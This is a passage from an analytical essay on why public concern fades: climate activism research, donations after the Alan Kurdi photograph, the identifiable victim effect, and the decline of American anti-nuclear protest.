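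The model may also not carry over to a collective risk. Van Zomeren and colleagues only included protest by members of a disadvantaged group about that group's problems, such as students facing higher fees or residents who don't want a wind farm nearby. These groups have a clear boundary and usually somebody to blame. Climate change fits the model fairly well, because it harms some people much more than others and activists can blame oil companies and governments. A danger that threatened everyone equally, with no obvious culprit, would fit it less well. The evidence is also mostly Western, since Agostini and van Zomeren classed only 29 of the 264 identity effects as non-Western.

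### Fear of the climate and fear of the police

Uysal, Martinez and Vestergren (2024), in *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, examined activist identity and fear of the future in two surveys and two experiments in Germany with 1,027 people, most of them students. They asked how strongly people identified as climate activists and how likely they thought two kinds of harm were: what the researchers call the existential risk of the climate crisis, and the political risk of protesting, meaning arrest or police violence.

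In the first survey, 325 people rated the climate risk at 4.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, but their identification as activists at only 2.4. When almost everyone is worried, worry is of little use for distinguishing those who act from those who don't. It still predicted willingness to act, but identity predicted it more than twice as strongly. Once Uysal and colleagues took identity and risk into account, group efficacy had no clear effect. Neither did the belief that one's own contribution matters, which the arithmetic of the 5-pence protest makes so important.

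The second survey separated confrontational action, such as occupying sites or damaging property, from non-confrontational action, such as joining an organisation or a demonstration. Each figure below is the change in willingness, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor.

| Predictor | Confrontational action | Non-confrontational action |
|---|---|---|
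| Activist identity | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Climate risk | 0.09 (not clearly above zero) | 0.26 |
| Risk of arrest or police violence | 0.15 | 0.08 (not clearly above zero) |

Uysal and colleagues suggest two reasons why people who expect police violence are more willing to confront the police. Heavy-handed policing may change what activists regard as legitimate, and people who expect rough treatment whatever they do may as well choose the tactic that puts more pressure on governments. The causation could also run the other way. People who already plan to block a factory may expect to be arrested because such protests often lead to arrests.

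The two experiments were meant to test whether perceived risk causes people to take part in climate protest. Participants read invented newspaper articles that described climate change as worse or better than expected, or as near or distant, and policing as violent or restrained. The articles about policing changed how risky people thought protest was, but not their willingness to take part. The climate articles did not change how risky people thought climate change was. In the first experiment, people who read the alarming version rated the climate risk at 3.93 and people who read the reassuring one at 3.87, a difference that could easily be chance. Uysal and colleagues therefore found no causal effect of climate risk on action, but their experiments could not properly test for one. They also did not test whether identity causes action, because they measured it without trying to change it.

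"Existential" is also a strong word for what the studies measured. Participants in three of the four studies rated how likely the climate crisis was to cause "the extinction of species" and to have a negative impact on people's lives. Someone who expects some species to die out and summers to get hotter can give the top answer to both. The results are therefore about fear of serious environmental harm and may not apply to fear of human extinction.

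### Letters to children and pictures of floods

It may be easier for an experiment to change how relevant a danger feels than to change people's identity. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 short exercises or to a control group that did none. Some aimed to make climate change feel relevant, others to make people think about the future, and others to convince them that their actions have an effect.

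Asking people to write about why climate news mattered to people they knew was the best way to make them want to share news articles, but it did not clearly raise their intentions to act, for example by driving less, donating or volunteering. Six other exercises did raise those intentions, and all six involved thinking about the future. The most effective asked people to imagine themselves living through a future damaged by climate change. The second most effective asked them to write a letter to a child they were close to, for the child to read as an adult. Imagining a good future brought about by climate action did not clearly raise people's intentions to act.

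These results fit only part of the social identity account. Relationships clearly matter, but the letter was addressed to a particular child, not to a movement or humanity, so it may have worked through empathy more than group feeling. The results also cast doubt on the idea that a belief in efficacy motivates people to act. Thirteen of the 17 exercises convinced people that climate actions would have more impact if many people took them, yet most of those exercises didn't make people more likely to say they would act.

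Sinclair and colleagues measured intentions a few minutes after the exercise, so they don't know whether anyone drove less the following month. They also describe an earlier international comparison of 11 exercises, none of which increased climate action. Several reduced it, including some of the best at getting people to share information.

*Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) came closer to measuring behaviour by counting clicks on Facebook adverts in a field trial with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. The adverts invited people to a local talk and reached more than 350,000 people in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. Some asked politely, and others urged people not to stand by. The trial combined each wording with a picture of flooding, of a protest or of a diverse set of participants.

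LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that adverts urging people to act worked better than adverts asking them to, and that the best combination was urging with a picture of a flood. Focus groups had said they preferred the polite version, which is a good reason to distrust what people say will persuade them. Pictures of protesters and of diverse participants, which show the group a reader might join, did worse than the flood. This doesn't contradict the identity research, because the adverts were for people who mostly weren't in the movement yet, but it suggests that pictures of a threat may be better than pictures of a group at getting strangers' attention.

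Shreedhar acknowledges in LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026) that a click is not much of a commitment, and the researchers could not measure how many people came to the talks. The response was weakest in Cardiff, even though it has a higher flood risk than the other two cities. She thinks a risk changes behaviour only if people know about it and connect it with climate change.

### From the 2019 strikes to 2026

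The climate movement quickly became a mass movement. In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, began skipping school to sit outside the Swedish parliament, and pupils elsewhere copied her. On 15 March 2019 more than a million people joined school strikes around the world, and organisers counted over seven million during a week of strikes that September. Extinction Rebellion, which launched in Britain in October 2018, occupied Waterloo Bridge and other London sites for 11 days in April 2019, and police made more than 1,000 arrests.

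On 1 May 2019 the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and in June Britain wrote a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 into law. The climate protests did not start the process that led to the law, because ministers had asked their official advisers to look at such a target in mid-October 2018, before Extinction Rebellion had held its first action. The protests may still have made the law easier to pass.

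More people also came to see the environment as a top issue. In June 2019 about a quarter of Britons in YouGov's tracker placed it among the country's top three, a record at the time. Kenward and Brick, in *Large-scale disruptive activism strengthened environmental attitudes in the United Kingdom*, surveyed people around the time of the April occupation and found a small increase in environmental concern. They had no unexposed group for comparison because the whole country heard about the protests at once. Thunberg, a David Attenborough documentary and the school strikes were also in the news that month and could also have contributed to the increase.

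Disruption can also put people off. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, showed Americans descriptions of protests and found that extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, reduced support for the movement. Observers thought the protesters were less moral and identified with them less. In real campaigns, disruption may benefit other groups in the movement. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed Britons before and after Just Stop Oil, a group that opposed new oil and gas projects, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. This suggests that a disruptive group can be unpopular and still help its cause, although the evidence is also correlational.

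The pandemic abruptly stopped mass protest, and attendance never fully recovered. Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, counted about 1.4 million people at its German demonstrations in September 2019. At its main September strikes there, it counted about 620,000 in 2021, 250,000 in 2023 and 75,000 in 2024, a fall of about 95% in five years. Organisers tend to overcount, but there is no reason to think they began to do so less.

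The disruptive groups faded later. Extinction Rebellion announced at the start of 2023 that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic, and Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its direct action. Letzte Generation ("Last Generation"), a German group known for blocking roads, was "now history" by June 2025, according to an article by Lana Henzler listed on The Ecologist's *extinction rebellion* page. Extinction Rebellion UK still describes its mission as nonviolent rebellion, but in 2026 the suggestions to supporters in its *Actions Packs and Themes* included actions much less demanding than sitting on Waterloo Bridge, such as sharing a film of a climate briefing, calling for a televised screening and signing an open letter.

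The salience of the environment in Britain peaked two years after the largest climate strikes. It fell in the spring of 2020, when the coronavirus dominated every list of problems, and then recovered. In November 2021, during the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow, a record 40% of Britons named the environment as an important issue in the monthly index of the polling company Ipsos. The strikes were already much smaller by then, so the peak was probably due more to the summit and the news coverage than to the number of protesters. By 2025 respondents named immigration, the economy and the health service far more often than the environment.

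### The finite pool of worry

One explanation for the dip in 2020 is that people have a "finite pool of worry". Elke Weber, an American psychologist, and others have argued that concern about one danger falls when another takes its place. If this is right, any movement about a distant risk will lose public support whenever there is a war, a recession or an epidemic.

Recessions provide some evidence that economic worries can reduce concern about climate change. Kahn and Kotchen (2010), in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". Residents also became less likely to say that global warming was happening. The searches only measure attention, but a shift in attention is a weaker explanation for the change in what residents said.

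The pandemic was a much harsher test of the hypothesis, and the results counted against it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants rated it as a bigger threat than Covid-19. The first survey took place in the month of the London occupation, when concern should, if anything, have been unusually high, which makes the lack of a fall more striking. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found, in data from the United States, Italy and China, that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but they did not find that worry about one reduced worry about the other.

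People's attention, then, seems to be more limited than their worry, as Wlezien's account of salience would predict. If people stay worried but stop paying attention, campaigners mainly need to reach them and give them something to do, rather than frighten them again after each crisis. The German figures suggest that this is hard too. Concern about the climate there remained among the highest in the world, according to Uysal and colleagues, while the demonstrations shrank.

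### When a cause belongs to one party

An activist identity gives people a reason to act, but it also leads others to see the cause as belonging to a particular group. In Uysal and colleagues' four German samples, the average participant placed themselves between 2.5 and 3.8 on a political scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). Those samples were not representative, but the result fits the common view that climate activists lean left. A conservative who worries about floods may agree with all the activists' factual claims and still not want to be an activist.

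In the United States, concern about climate change has become associated with the Democratic Party. In *A Widening Gap* (2008), Dunlap and McCright reported that in Gallup polls from the late 1990s, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figure was about three quarters among Democrats and roughly four in ten among Republicans. Most of the gap came from Democrats becoming more convinced, so polarisation did not reduce concern overall. But it made concern much less useful, because American climate laws usually need some votes from both parties. The gap over priorities was larger. In a January 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress.

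Activists are probably not the main cause of the party divide over climate. The parties had moved apart long before Thunberg's first strike, and politicians, oil companies and partisan media all contributed. But once a cause has a party label, that label can affect how people judge proposals they might otherwise like. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, showed Americans the same climate policies and varied which party supposedly backed them. Both Democrats and Republicans favoured a policy more when their own party backed it. Most of the Republicans surveyed also believed that climate change was happening, but many lacked a way to support action on it without siding with the Democrats.

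## The Alan Kurdi photograph and the fall in aid to refugees

The response to the photograph of Alan Kurdi rose and fell within about six weeks, whereas climate protest took years to grow and decline. A Swedish charity recorded the response day by day. The donors were in no danger themselves, so the case shows how long people stay concerned about strangers rather than how long they stay afraid of a collective risk. It is still relevant because asking people to act on behalf of all humanity also means asking them to care about strangers.

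On 2 September 2015 an inflatable boat capsized off Bodrum in Turkey on its way to the Greek island of Kos. Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy, was among those who drowned, along with his brother and mother. The Turkish journalist Nilüfer Demir photographed the boy's body on the beach, and most newspapers called him Aylan. Vis and Goriunova (2015), in *The Iconic Image on Social Media*, traced the picture from Turkey through the Middle East to an official at Human Rights Watch, whose post made it go viral. It reached almost 20 million screens in 12 hours, through about 30,000 tweets. People also began to say "refugees" instead of "migrants".

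By then the war in Syria had lasted more than four years and had killed an estimated 250,000 people. Monitoring groups regularly published the death toll, but the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues (2017) found that Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" jumped only after the photograph appeared. The searches declined over several weeks but were still above their August level in late September. On Twitter, according to The Open University's *When the public speaks*, tweets with the boy's name were short-lived, while the number of tweets about Syria more than doubled.

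Governments reacted within days. Australia, which had long held asylum seekers in offshore detention, promised to take an extra 12,000 refugees. World Vision Australia said its donations rose 3,000%, according to The Conversation.

### A half-life of three days

The best record of how long the response lasted comes from a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees. The fund opened on 4 August 2015, about a month before the photograph, so its records include a normal week for comparison. Slovic and his colleagues calculated average daily donations, excluding single gifts of more than a million kronor.

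| Week | Average given per day (kronor) | Excess over the week before the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | 1,874,153 |
| Second week after | 404,626 | 370,342 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | 23,706 |

Donations in the first week were almost 56 times their earlier level. The number of gifts rose more than 100-fold, so the average gift must have shrunk to about half its earlier size or less. The photograph seems to have brought in many people who each gave a modest sum.

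The excess fell by about 80% between the first week and the second:

370,342 / 1,874,153 = 0.1976.

If donations decline at a constant rate, their half-life is the time it takes for the excess to halve. Here it is

7 days × ln(0.5) / ln(0.1976) ≈ 3.0 days.

The sixth week came five weeks after the first, so at this rate the excess should have been

1,874,153 × 0.1976⁵ ≈ 565 kronor a day.

The actual excess was about 23,700 kronor, some 42 times what it would have been if it had kept halving every three days. Between the second week and the sixth, it took about seven days to halve on average. So donations fell sharply at first, and the decline then appears to have slowed.

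That slower decline may not be real. Slovic and his colleagues found that the amount given in week six did not differ significantly from the amount before the photograph, and the number of gifts had returned to normal a week earlier. An excess of 23,706 kronor a day is about 166,000 kronor over a week. A single donor could have given all of it, since only gifts above a million kronor were left out. The starting level is also uncertain because it comes from a single week. If a normal week in that period brought in 57,000 kronor a day rather than 34,000, the excess would almost disappear.

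### Fast and slow forgetting

If the slower decline is real, research on collective memory offers a possible explanation. Candia and colleagues (2019) argue that people pay attention to something for two reasons. They talk about it, which fades quickly, and they come across records of it, such as articles and films, which fades slowly. Some of the talk also produces new records. In each period the model works as follows:

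- talk next period = (1 − *p* − *r*) × talk now
- records next period = (1 − *q*) × records now + *r* × talk now

Here *p* is the share of talk that dies away each period, *r* is the share that turns into records, and *q* is the share of attention to records that disappears. Total attention is talk plus attention to records. In this example, which uses invented values, *p* is 0.75, *r* and *q* are both 0.05, and each period is one week.

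| Week | Talk | Records | Total | Total if it kept falling by 75% a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.1 |

By week five, about 5% of the original attention would remain, nearly all of it from records, and this remainder would then decline by about 5% a week. A reader who saw only the first two rows would expect almost nothing to remain by week five.

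Candia and colleagues fitted this model to nearly half a million physics papers, 1.7 million patents, and thousands of songs, films and athletes' biographies. It generally described the decline better than two simpler curves. The Swedish donations fell in a similar pattern, but they can't confirm the model because it has four adjustable numbers (the starting level and the three rates) and the published averages give only three points after the photograph. With so few points, the model could fit almost any decline.

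The timescales also differ greatly. In Candia and colleagues' data, talk remained important for about 5.6 years for songs and 20 to 30 years for athletes, rather than a fortnight. A two-speed decline can also be explained without a special theory of memory. If most donors give on the day they see a picture and a few wait until they are next paid, daily donations will fall quickly and then slowly. Daily figures for all the weeks of several appeals would help to separate these explanations.

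### One child or many

The usual explanation for the donations is the identifiable victim effect, in which one named child moves people more than a death toll does. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) discusses four possible causes. An identified victim is vivid, is certain to suffer unless somebody helps, is already in danger when people decide whether to help, and is the whole group at risk. The paper's experiments gave most support to the last cause. That is a little encouraging for campaigns about human extinction, which would threaten the whole group, but the potential victims lack the other three features.

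In the best-known experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007, *Sympathy and callousness*) paid people five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity for hungry children in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to remove most of the increase in donations that the story produced.

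Later researchers could not reproduce the difference. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the research with about 1,000 people, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as a failed replication. Whether people read about Rokia or the statistics explained 0.0% of the variation in the amount they said they would give, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.3%. One weakness is that no one actually donated money. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated another classic experiment that had found a preference for single identified victims. They tested 2,003 Americans and also failed to replicate the original result.

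Earlier research had already suggested that the effect was small. In *The identifiable victim effect*, Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of .05 between seeing an identified victim and helping, which means that identification explained about a quarter of 1% of the variation in helping. A correlation of .05 is within the range that Maier and colleagues considered plausible, so the failed replication and the positive meta-analysis are compatible. With an effect of this size, a person who sees a named victim would give more than a person who sees a statistic about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Maier and colleagues also found signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones, so the true average could be smaller.

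The effect seems more reliable under some conditions. Lee and Feeley found it mainly when an appeal asked for money and showed a photograph of a single child who was living in poverty and bore little blame for the situation. Alan Kurdi's case met almost all of these conditions, so if the effect exists anywhere, it should have appeared in September 2015.

Slovic's group found that compassion fade, meaning a weaker response to more victims, can begin with the second victim. In a 2014 study, people felt less good about donating to two needy children than to one, even though they saw each child's photograph, name and age. Those whose feelings dropped also tended to give less. Slovic and his colleagues think that people find it hard to scale up an emotion, and that they see an individual, unlike a group, as a coherent whole. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259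 participants, also found that larger groups of victims tended to receive less help.

Maier and colleagues instead take their result to suggest that people take little account of numbers, since their participants offered about as much for one child as for millions. If so, the problem is that people are no more generous when 250,000 have died than when one has, not that seeing a face makes them unusually generous.

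None of these experiments comes close to explaining a 56-fold increase. Participants were on their own when they read about a victim, while people saw the photograph of Alan Kurdi at the same time as many others they knew. They saw friends share it, heard politicians respond to it and found appeals for money next to it. Each of these experiences could have increased donations, and an experiment that compares one description with another leaves them all out.

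The Kurdi case is also subject to selection bias, because people remember the photographs that had an effect. Other children drowned in the Mediterranean that year, and the public hardly noticed. In August 2016 a picture of Omran Daqneesh, a boy dazed and bloodied in an ambulance in Aleppo, also travelled around the world. *Solidarity, Social Media, and the "Refugee Crisis"* finds that people acted in response to Kurdi's image but not to Daqneesh's. Daqneesh was also a single, blameless child, so an identifiable victim is evidently not enough to make people act. Unlike Kurdi, he survived, and he was in a city under attack rather than at Europe's border, where volunteers could meet the people arriving.

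### From a photograph to a group

Social identity theory offers a different explanation, that the photograph mattered because it gave people a group to join. Thomas, Cary and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Social Media in Shaping Solidarity and Compassion Fade*, surveyed 237 Australians in September 2015 and again in November 2016. They asked whether participants had recently seen a picture of the refugee crisis that had strongly affected their views, and 78% said they had. They did not name Alan Kurdi, to avoid leading people.

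Thomas and colleagues expected contact with the image online to create what they call a pro-refugee group consciousness. They measured this by asking people whether they saw themselves as supporters of Syrian refugees, how much outrage and sympathy they felt, and whether they thought Australians could help by acting together. These measures roughly match the components of the social identity model of collective action. They also measured solidarity, which combined feeling close to refugees with signing petitions and donating.

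In September 2015, people with one standard deviation more contact through social media scored 0.92 higher on group consciousness. People who scored one unit higher on group consciousness scored 0.87 higher on solidarity. Over the following year, people whose contact through social media fell the most tended to lose the most group consciousness (0.80), and those who lost group consciousness tended to lose solidarity (0.71).

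These links are unusually strong. A coefficient of 0.92 implies that contact through social media accounts for about 85% of the differences in group consciousness, which is hard to believe of any measure of media use. The statistical method makes coefficients larger by correcting for measurement error, and an administrative error had lost about half of the first-wave answers on social media, so the model had to estimate the missing ones. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because Thomas and colleagues measured contact and group consciousness in the same survey, and people who already supported refugees probably spent more time reading about them.

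The participants were also unusual. They came from the mailing lists of two non-governmental organisations and had joined a project about global poverty. Their average age was 53, and nearly three quarters had a university degree. The group scored 6.2 out of 7 for sympathy with refugees. Thomas and colleagues point out that about four in five Australians support charities in some way, but few of them would have scored that high.

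The averages show which parts of their support declined.

| Measure, on a scale from 1 to 7 | September 2015 | November 2016 | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Australians can help together | 5.63 | 5.19 | −0.39 |
| Intention to donate or sign a petition | 5.13 | 4.60 | −0.35 |
| Seeing oneself as a supporter of refugees | 5.31 | 4.90 | −0.32 |
| Sympathy | 6.20 | 6.09 | −0.12 |
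| Outrage | 4.81 | 4.69 | −0.08 (not clearly different from zero) |

Fourteen months after the photograph, these Australians felt nearly as much sympathy and outrage as before. Their belief in what the group could achieve, their identification with it and their intention to act had fallen more. These results fit the difference between concern and mobilisation better than "compassion fade", the phrase Thomas and colleagues use for a fall over time.

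Support for refugees even grew in one test, in which the researchers offered to donate ten cents to either Syrian refugees or disadvantaged Australian children and asked participants to choose. The share who chose the refugees rose from 74% to 83% among the roughly 115 people with complete answers. The amount was tiny and did not come from the participants, but this was the survey's only measure of solidarity that did not rely on self-reports.

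A six-country survey, also correlational, suggests that the pattern may extend beyond Australian charity supporters. In The Conversation, the researchers report that people in Hungary, Romania, Germany, Britain, the United States and Australia who had seen the image on social media also felt more sympathy and guilt, identified more with supporters of refugees and had more faith in joint action. People who scored higher on these measures allocated more of a one-dollar payment to refugees rather than to children in their own country, though the link was slightly weaker in Romania.

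### Distress and withdrawal

Thomas and colleagues also considered two emotions that might explain why people stopped following the issue. One was distress, here mainly sadness about the refugees' situation, which might make people stop paying attention once the crisis seemed impossible to solve. The other was fear of refugees, which terrorist attacks in Europe might have increased.

The researchers found that distress predicted the change in contact through social media, with a coefficient of 0.63. Fear had a coefficient of −0.25, just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .07). They concluded that distress, but not fear, had led people to withdraw.

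But the coefficient for distress seems to have the wrong sign for that conclusion. The change scores rise with the November 2016 values and fall with the September 2015 values, which suggests that the researchers subtracted the earlier value from the later one. If so, a positive coefficient would mean that more distressed people reduced their contact less, or even increased it. The estimated effect of distress on changes in solidarity is also positive (0.36). On this reading, frightened people might have been the ones who turned away, although the evidence for that is weak.

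The timing of the measurements may explain the positive link. Thomas and colleagues asked about distress only in November 2016, when government forces were closing in on eastern Aleppo. Anyone still reading about Syria that month had good reason to feel sad, so continued attention may have caused the distress. Distress could still plausibly drive people away, and Thomas and colleagues cite earlier research in which sadness weakened collective action during a pay dispute, but this survey gives that idea little support.

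### Tweets before and after the Paris attacks

*After Aylan Kurdi* (Smith, McGarty and Thomas, 2018) analysed 41,253 tweets from 373 British users to avoid having to ask people about their feelings. The tweets came from the week before the photograph, the week it appeared and a week in mid-November, just after terrorists killed 130 people in Paris. Smith and colleagues counted uses of 12 pro-refugee terms and their variants, such as "refugeeswelcome" and "wehaveroom".

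These pro-refugee words made up 0.06% of the text before the photograph, 0.81% in the week it appeared and 0.12% in November. More than 90% of the increase had therefore disappeared after ten weeks, though they were still twice as common as before. However, Smith and colleagues found the users by searching for tweets about refugees after the photograph appeared, so people who happened to be interested in refugees that month were overrepresented, which exaggerates the rise.

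People who tweeted more about Alan Kurdi in September did not clearly express more solidarity in November. The direct link was −0.10, which could easily be chance. Smith and colleagues did find a small indirect link of 0.05. People who tweeted about Kurdi tended to use more words about threat at the time and more words about harm in November, and people who used more of those words tended to express more solidarity. Smith and colleagues take this indirect link as evidence against the charge of "slacktivism", the idea that online activism takes little effort and is soon forgotten.

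Such a small number is weak evidence for that reading. The study's measure of solidarity also included general words about friendship, loyalty and collective action, and its pro-refugee terms included "pray" and "solidarity". Many people would have used those words about Parisians in the week after the Paris attacks, so the November figures may overstate how much support for refugees remained.

The tweets show more clearly what people were talking about. In the week of the photograph, #refugeeswelcome was the most common hashtag, with 280 uses. In November, #parisattacks had 459 and #refugees had 43. Smith and colleagues also read samples of tweets that mentioned a threat. The share about threats to refugees fell from 27% to zero, while the share about threats from terrorism rose from 4% to 32%. Only 3% described refugees as a threat, so these users seem to have shifted their attention to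 terrorism more than they turned against refugees.

### Why the donations fell

Swedish donations had fallen back near their old level by the second week of October, a month before the Paris attacks, so terrorism can't explain the main fall, although journalists at the time often blamed it for the loss of sympathy. Terrorism might still have affected what happened afterwards, including the change in the Australians between 2015 and 2016.

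The distress explanation has a similar problem with timing. People might well despair of a war after another year of failed negotiations, but they are less likely to have despaired within a week or so, and the Swedish excess fell by about 80% between the first week and the second.

Fading news coverage fits the timing much better. Searches rose and fell over the same weeks as donations, and an appeal gets fewer gifts when fewer people are thinking about its subject. But coverage and public interest affect each other. The photograph spread on Twitter before most newspapers published it, and editors sometimes drop a story because readers have lost interest. The Swedish data can't show whether coverage or interest fell first. The number of people who needed help was not falling, since tens of thousands a month were seeking asylum in Sweden that autumn.

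An even simpler explanation is that most people willing to give had already done so. A woman who gave 500 kronor on 4 September and nothing on 11 September may have cared just as much on both days. Daily donations measure how many people decide to give on that day, so they will fall after any appeal that reaches its audience quickly, even if nobody stops caring. This probably explains part of the drop, so the three-day half-life is not a reliable measure of how quickly compassion faded. Researchers would need to follow individual donors to measure that.

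Slovic and his colleagues put more weight on the lack of effective ways to help. People moved by the photograph could easily give money, and did so at once, but they could not help end the war, and the United Nations Security Council was deadlocked. Slovic and his colleagues also suggest that governments value foreign lives less in their decisions than in their speeches, because leaders find it easier to defend a choice made for national security. In June 2016, nine months after the photograph, 51 US State Department officials signed a memo calling for military force against the Syrian government, but this was a dispute among insiders.

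This explanation doesn't account for the fall in donations, because Swedes could give to the Red Cross as easily in October as in September. It better explains why the first gift so rarely led to anything more, and it fits the Australian survey, in which belief in joint action fell further than sympathy did. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) similarly found that people felt less satisfaction in helping one child when reminded of other children they could not help. As the scale of the refugee crisis became clearer, people may have started to feel that the same gift achieved less.

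The Kony 2012 campaign suggests that giving people a task isn't enough either. In March 2012 the American charity Invisible Children released a 30-minute film about Joseph Kony, a Ugandan warlord who had abducted thousands of children and who was still free more than a decade later. The film passed 100 million views within a week. It presented Kony as the villain, and the charity asked supporters to cover their cities with posters on the night of 20 April. Thomas and colleagues cite research on the campaign as another case in which online activity helped to form a shared identity. Yet few people turned out on the night. By then critics had attacked the film for oversimplifying the conflict, and its director had suffered a public breakdown. The task was also only weakly connected to the aim, since putting up posters in cities such as Vancouver could do little to help catch a man in the central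 African forest.

### Monthly donors

Some of the Swedish aid did last. In August 2015, 106 people signed up to give to the Red Cross every month, and in September 1,061 did. Slovic and his colleagues report that only 0.02% of these monthly donors had left by January 2016, but that can't be right, because 0.02% of 1,061 is less than one person. The most likely explanation is that somebody wrote the proportion 0.02 as a percentage, and that 2%, or about 21 people, had left. Either way, almost everyone was still giving after four months, when one-off donations had long since returned to normal.

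The monthly donors' contributions were probably modest in comparison. If each of the 1,061 gave 200 kronor a month, a figure invented for illustration, they would contribute about 2.5 million kronor a year. They would need about six years to match the extra donations that the photograph brought in during the first fortnight, which came to about 15.7 million kronor. But predictable income is easier for a charity to plan with.

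The low dropout rate among monthly donors shows that their aid lasted, but it is much weaker evidence that their concern did. A monthly payment continues until the donor cancels it, so someone who forgets about Syria stops making one-off gifts but keeps making monthly ones. Some of these donors surely did stay concerned, since people who sign up for a monthly gift are probably more committed in the first place.

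The policy response to the photograph was more mixed. Within weeks, governments had promised to resettle 162,151 refugees, according to Amnesty International figures cited by Smith and colleagues, but a year later only a small proportion had arrived. Vis and Goriunova's contributors, writing within months of the event, were already disappointed. They described a forceful but brief reaction in Britain, where the government was planning tougher immigration law. They also described a volunteer campaign in Norway that seemed to have influenced local elections. Australia had promised 12,000 places, a fixed number that officials could work through whether or not the public was still interested, and they had granted all the visas by March 2017.

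## Fear of nuclear war and the freeze campaign

People who feared nuclear war were worried about a man-made catastrophe that had not happened yet and would probably kill them, whereas the Swedes who gave money in September 2015 were reacting to deaths that had already happened in a distant war. In the United States, protest against nuclear weapons became a mass movement twice, around 1960 and again in the early 1980s. Both times it shrank within a few years, even though the weapons remained.

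### Strontium in the milk

Gallup often asked Americans whether they expected another world war within five years, though it worded the 1951 question slightly differently. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) collects the answers. They are a reasonable guide to fear of nuclear war because most Americans expected any major war to be nuclear. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reports that between 63% and 79% had believed this in polls since 1946.

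| Date of poll | Expected a world war within five years | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | Korean War |
| November 1957 | 34% | A month after the Soviet satellite Sputnik |
| August 1959 | 19% | Pause in nuclear tests |
| September 1961 | 53% | Crisis over Berlin |
| April 1963 | 24% | Six months after the Cuban missile crisis |
| June 1965 | 34% | American escalation in Vietnam |

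The movement against the bomb did not rise and fall with these figures. Its main organisation, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), went public in November 1957, when only a third of Americans expected a world war. In late 1959, a few months after that share had dipped to a fifth, 77% wanted to continue the pause in nuclear tests.

Fear of fallout probably explains the difference. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how American tests in 1954 scattered radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and strontium-90 showed up in wheat and milk in 1959. A parent could worry about the milk without believing war was coming. One of SANE's best-known advertisements showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a little girl, above the words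 "Dr. Spock Is Worried."

Boyer also notes that opposition to testing fell when tension with the Soviet Union rose, and grew when it eased. If fear of war had been driving the campaign, we would expect the opposite. Perhaps Americans thought of "us" in a crisis as the nation, which needed its weapons, and in calmer times as everyone living under the fallout.

In September 1963, the Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. The movement faded almost at once. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded after only 25 came in the spring of 1964. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. According to Boyer, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and 16% did in 1965. He cites two polling sources, so the questions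 may have differed and the true fall could be smaller.

### Boyer's five explanations

Many critics at the time blamed the public's silence on the Pentagon and the arms industry. Boyer doubts that their influence is a sufficient explanation, because both were already powerful in the 1950s, when people were protesting. He offers five more explanations, some of which fit the dates better than others.

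**The danger seemed smaller.** The test ban and later treaties gave an impression of progress, though both superpowers kept building better weapons. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the test ban than in the five years before, although it had suspended testing for almost three of those earlier years. Boyer accepts that people had some reason to relax, since the danger depends on both how many weapons governments have and how likely they are to use them.

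The polls support this explanation only for the first year or two. Expectation of war had already fallen to 24% in April 1963, months before the treaty, so the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis probably calmed people more than the treaty did. By June 1965 the figure had risen back to 34%, about where it had been when SANE began, but the movement did not return. In March 1966, 21% thought a world war likely within a year, compared with 5% in April 1963, though Gallup asked the question differently.

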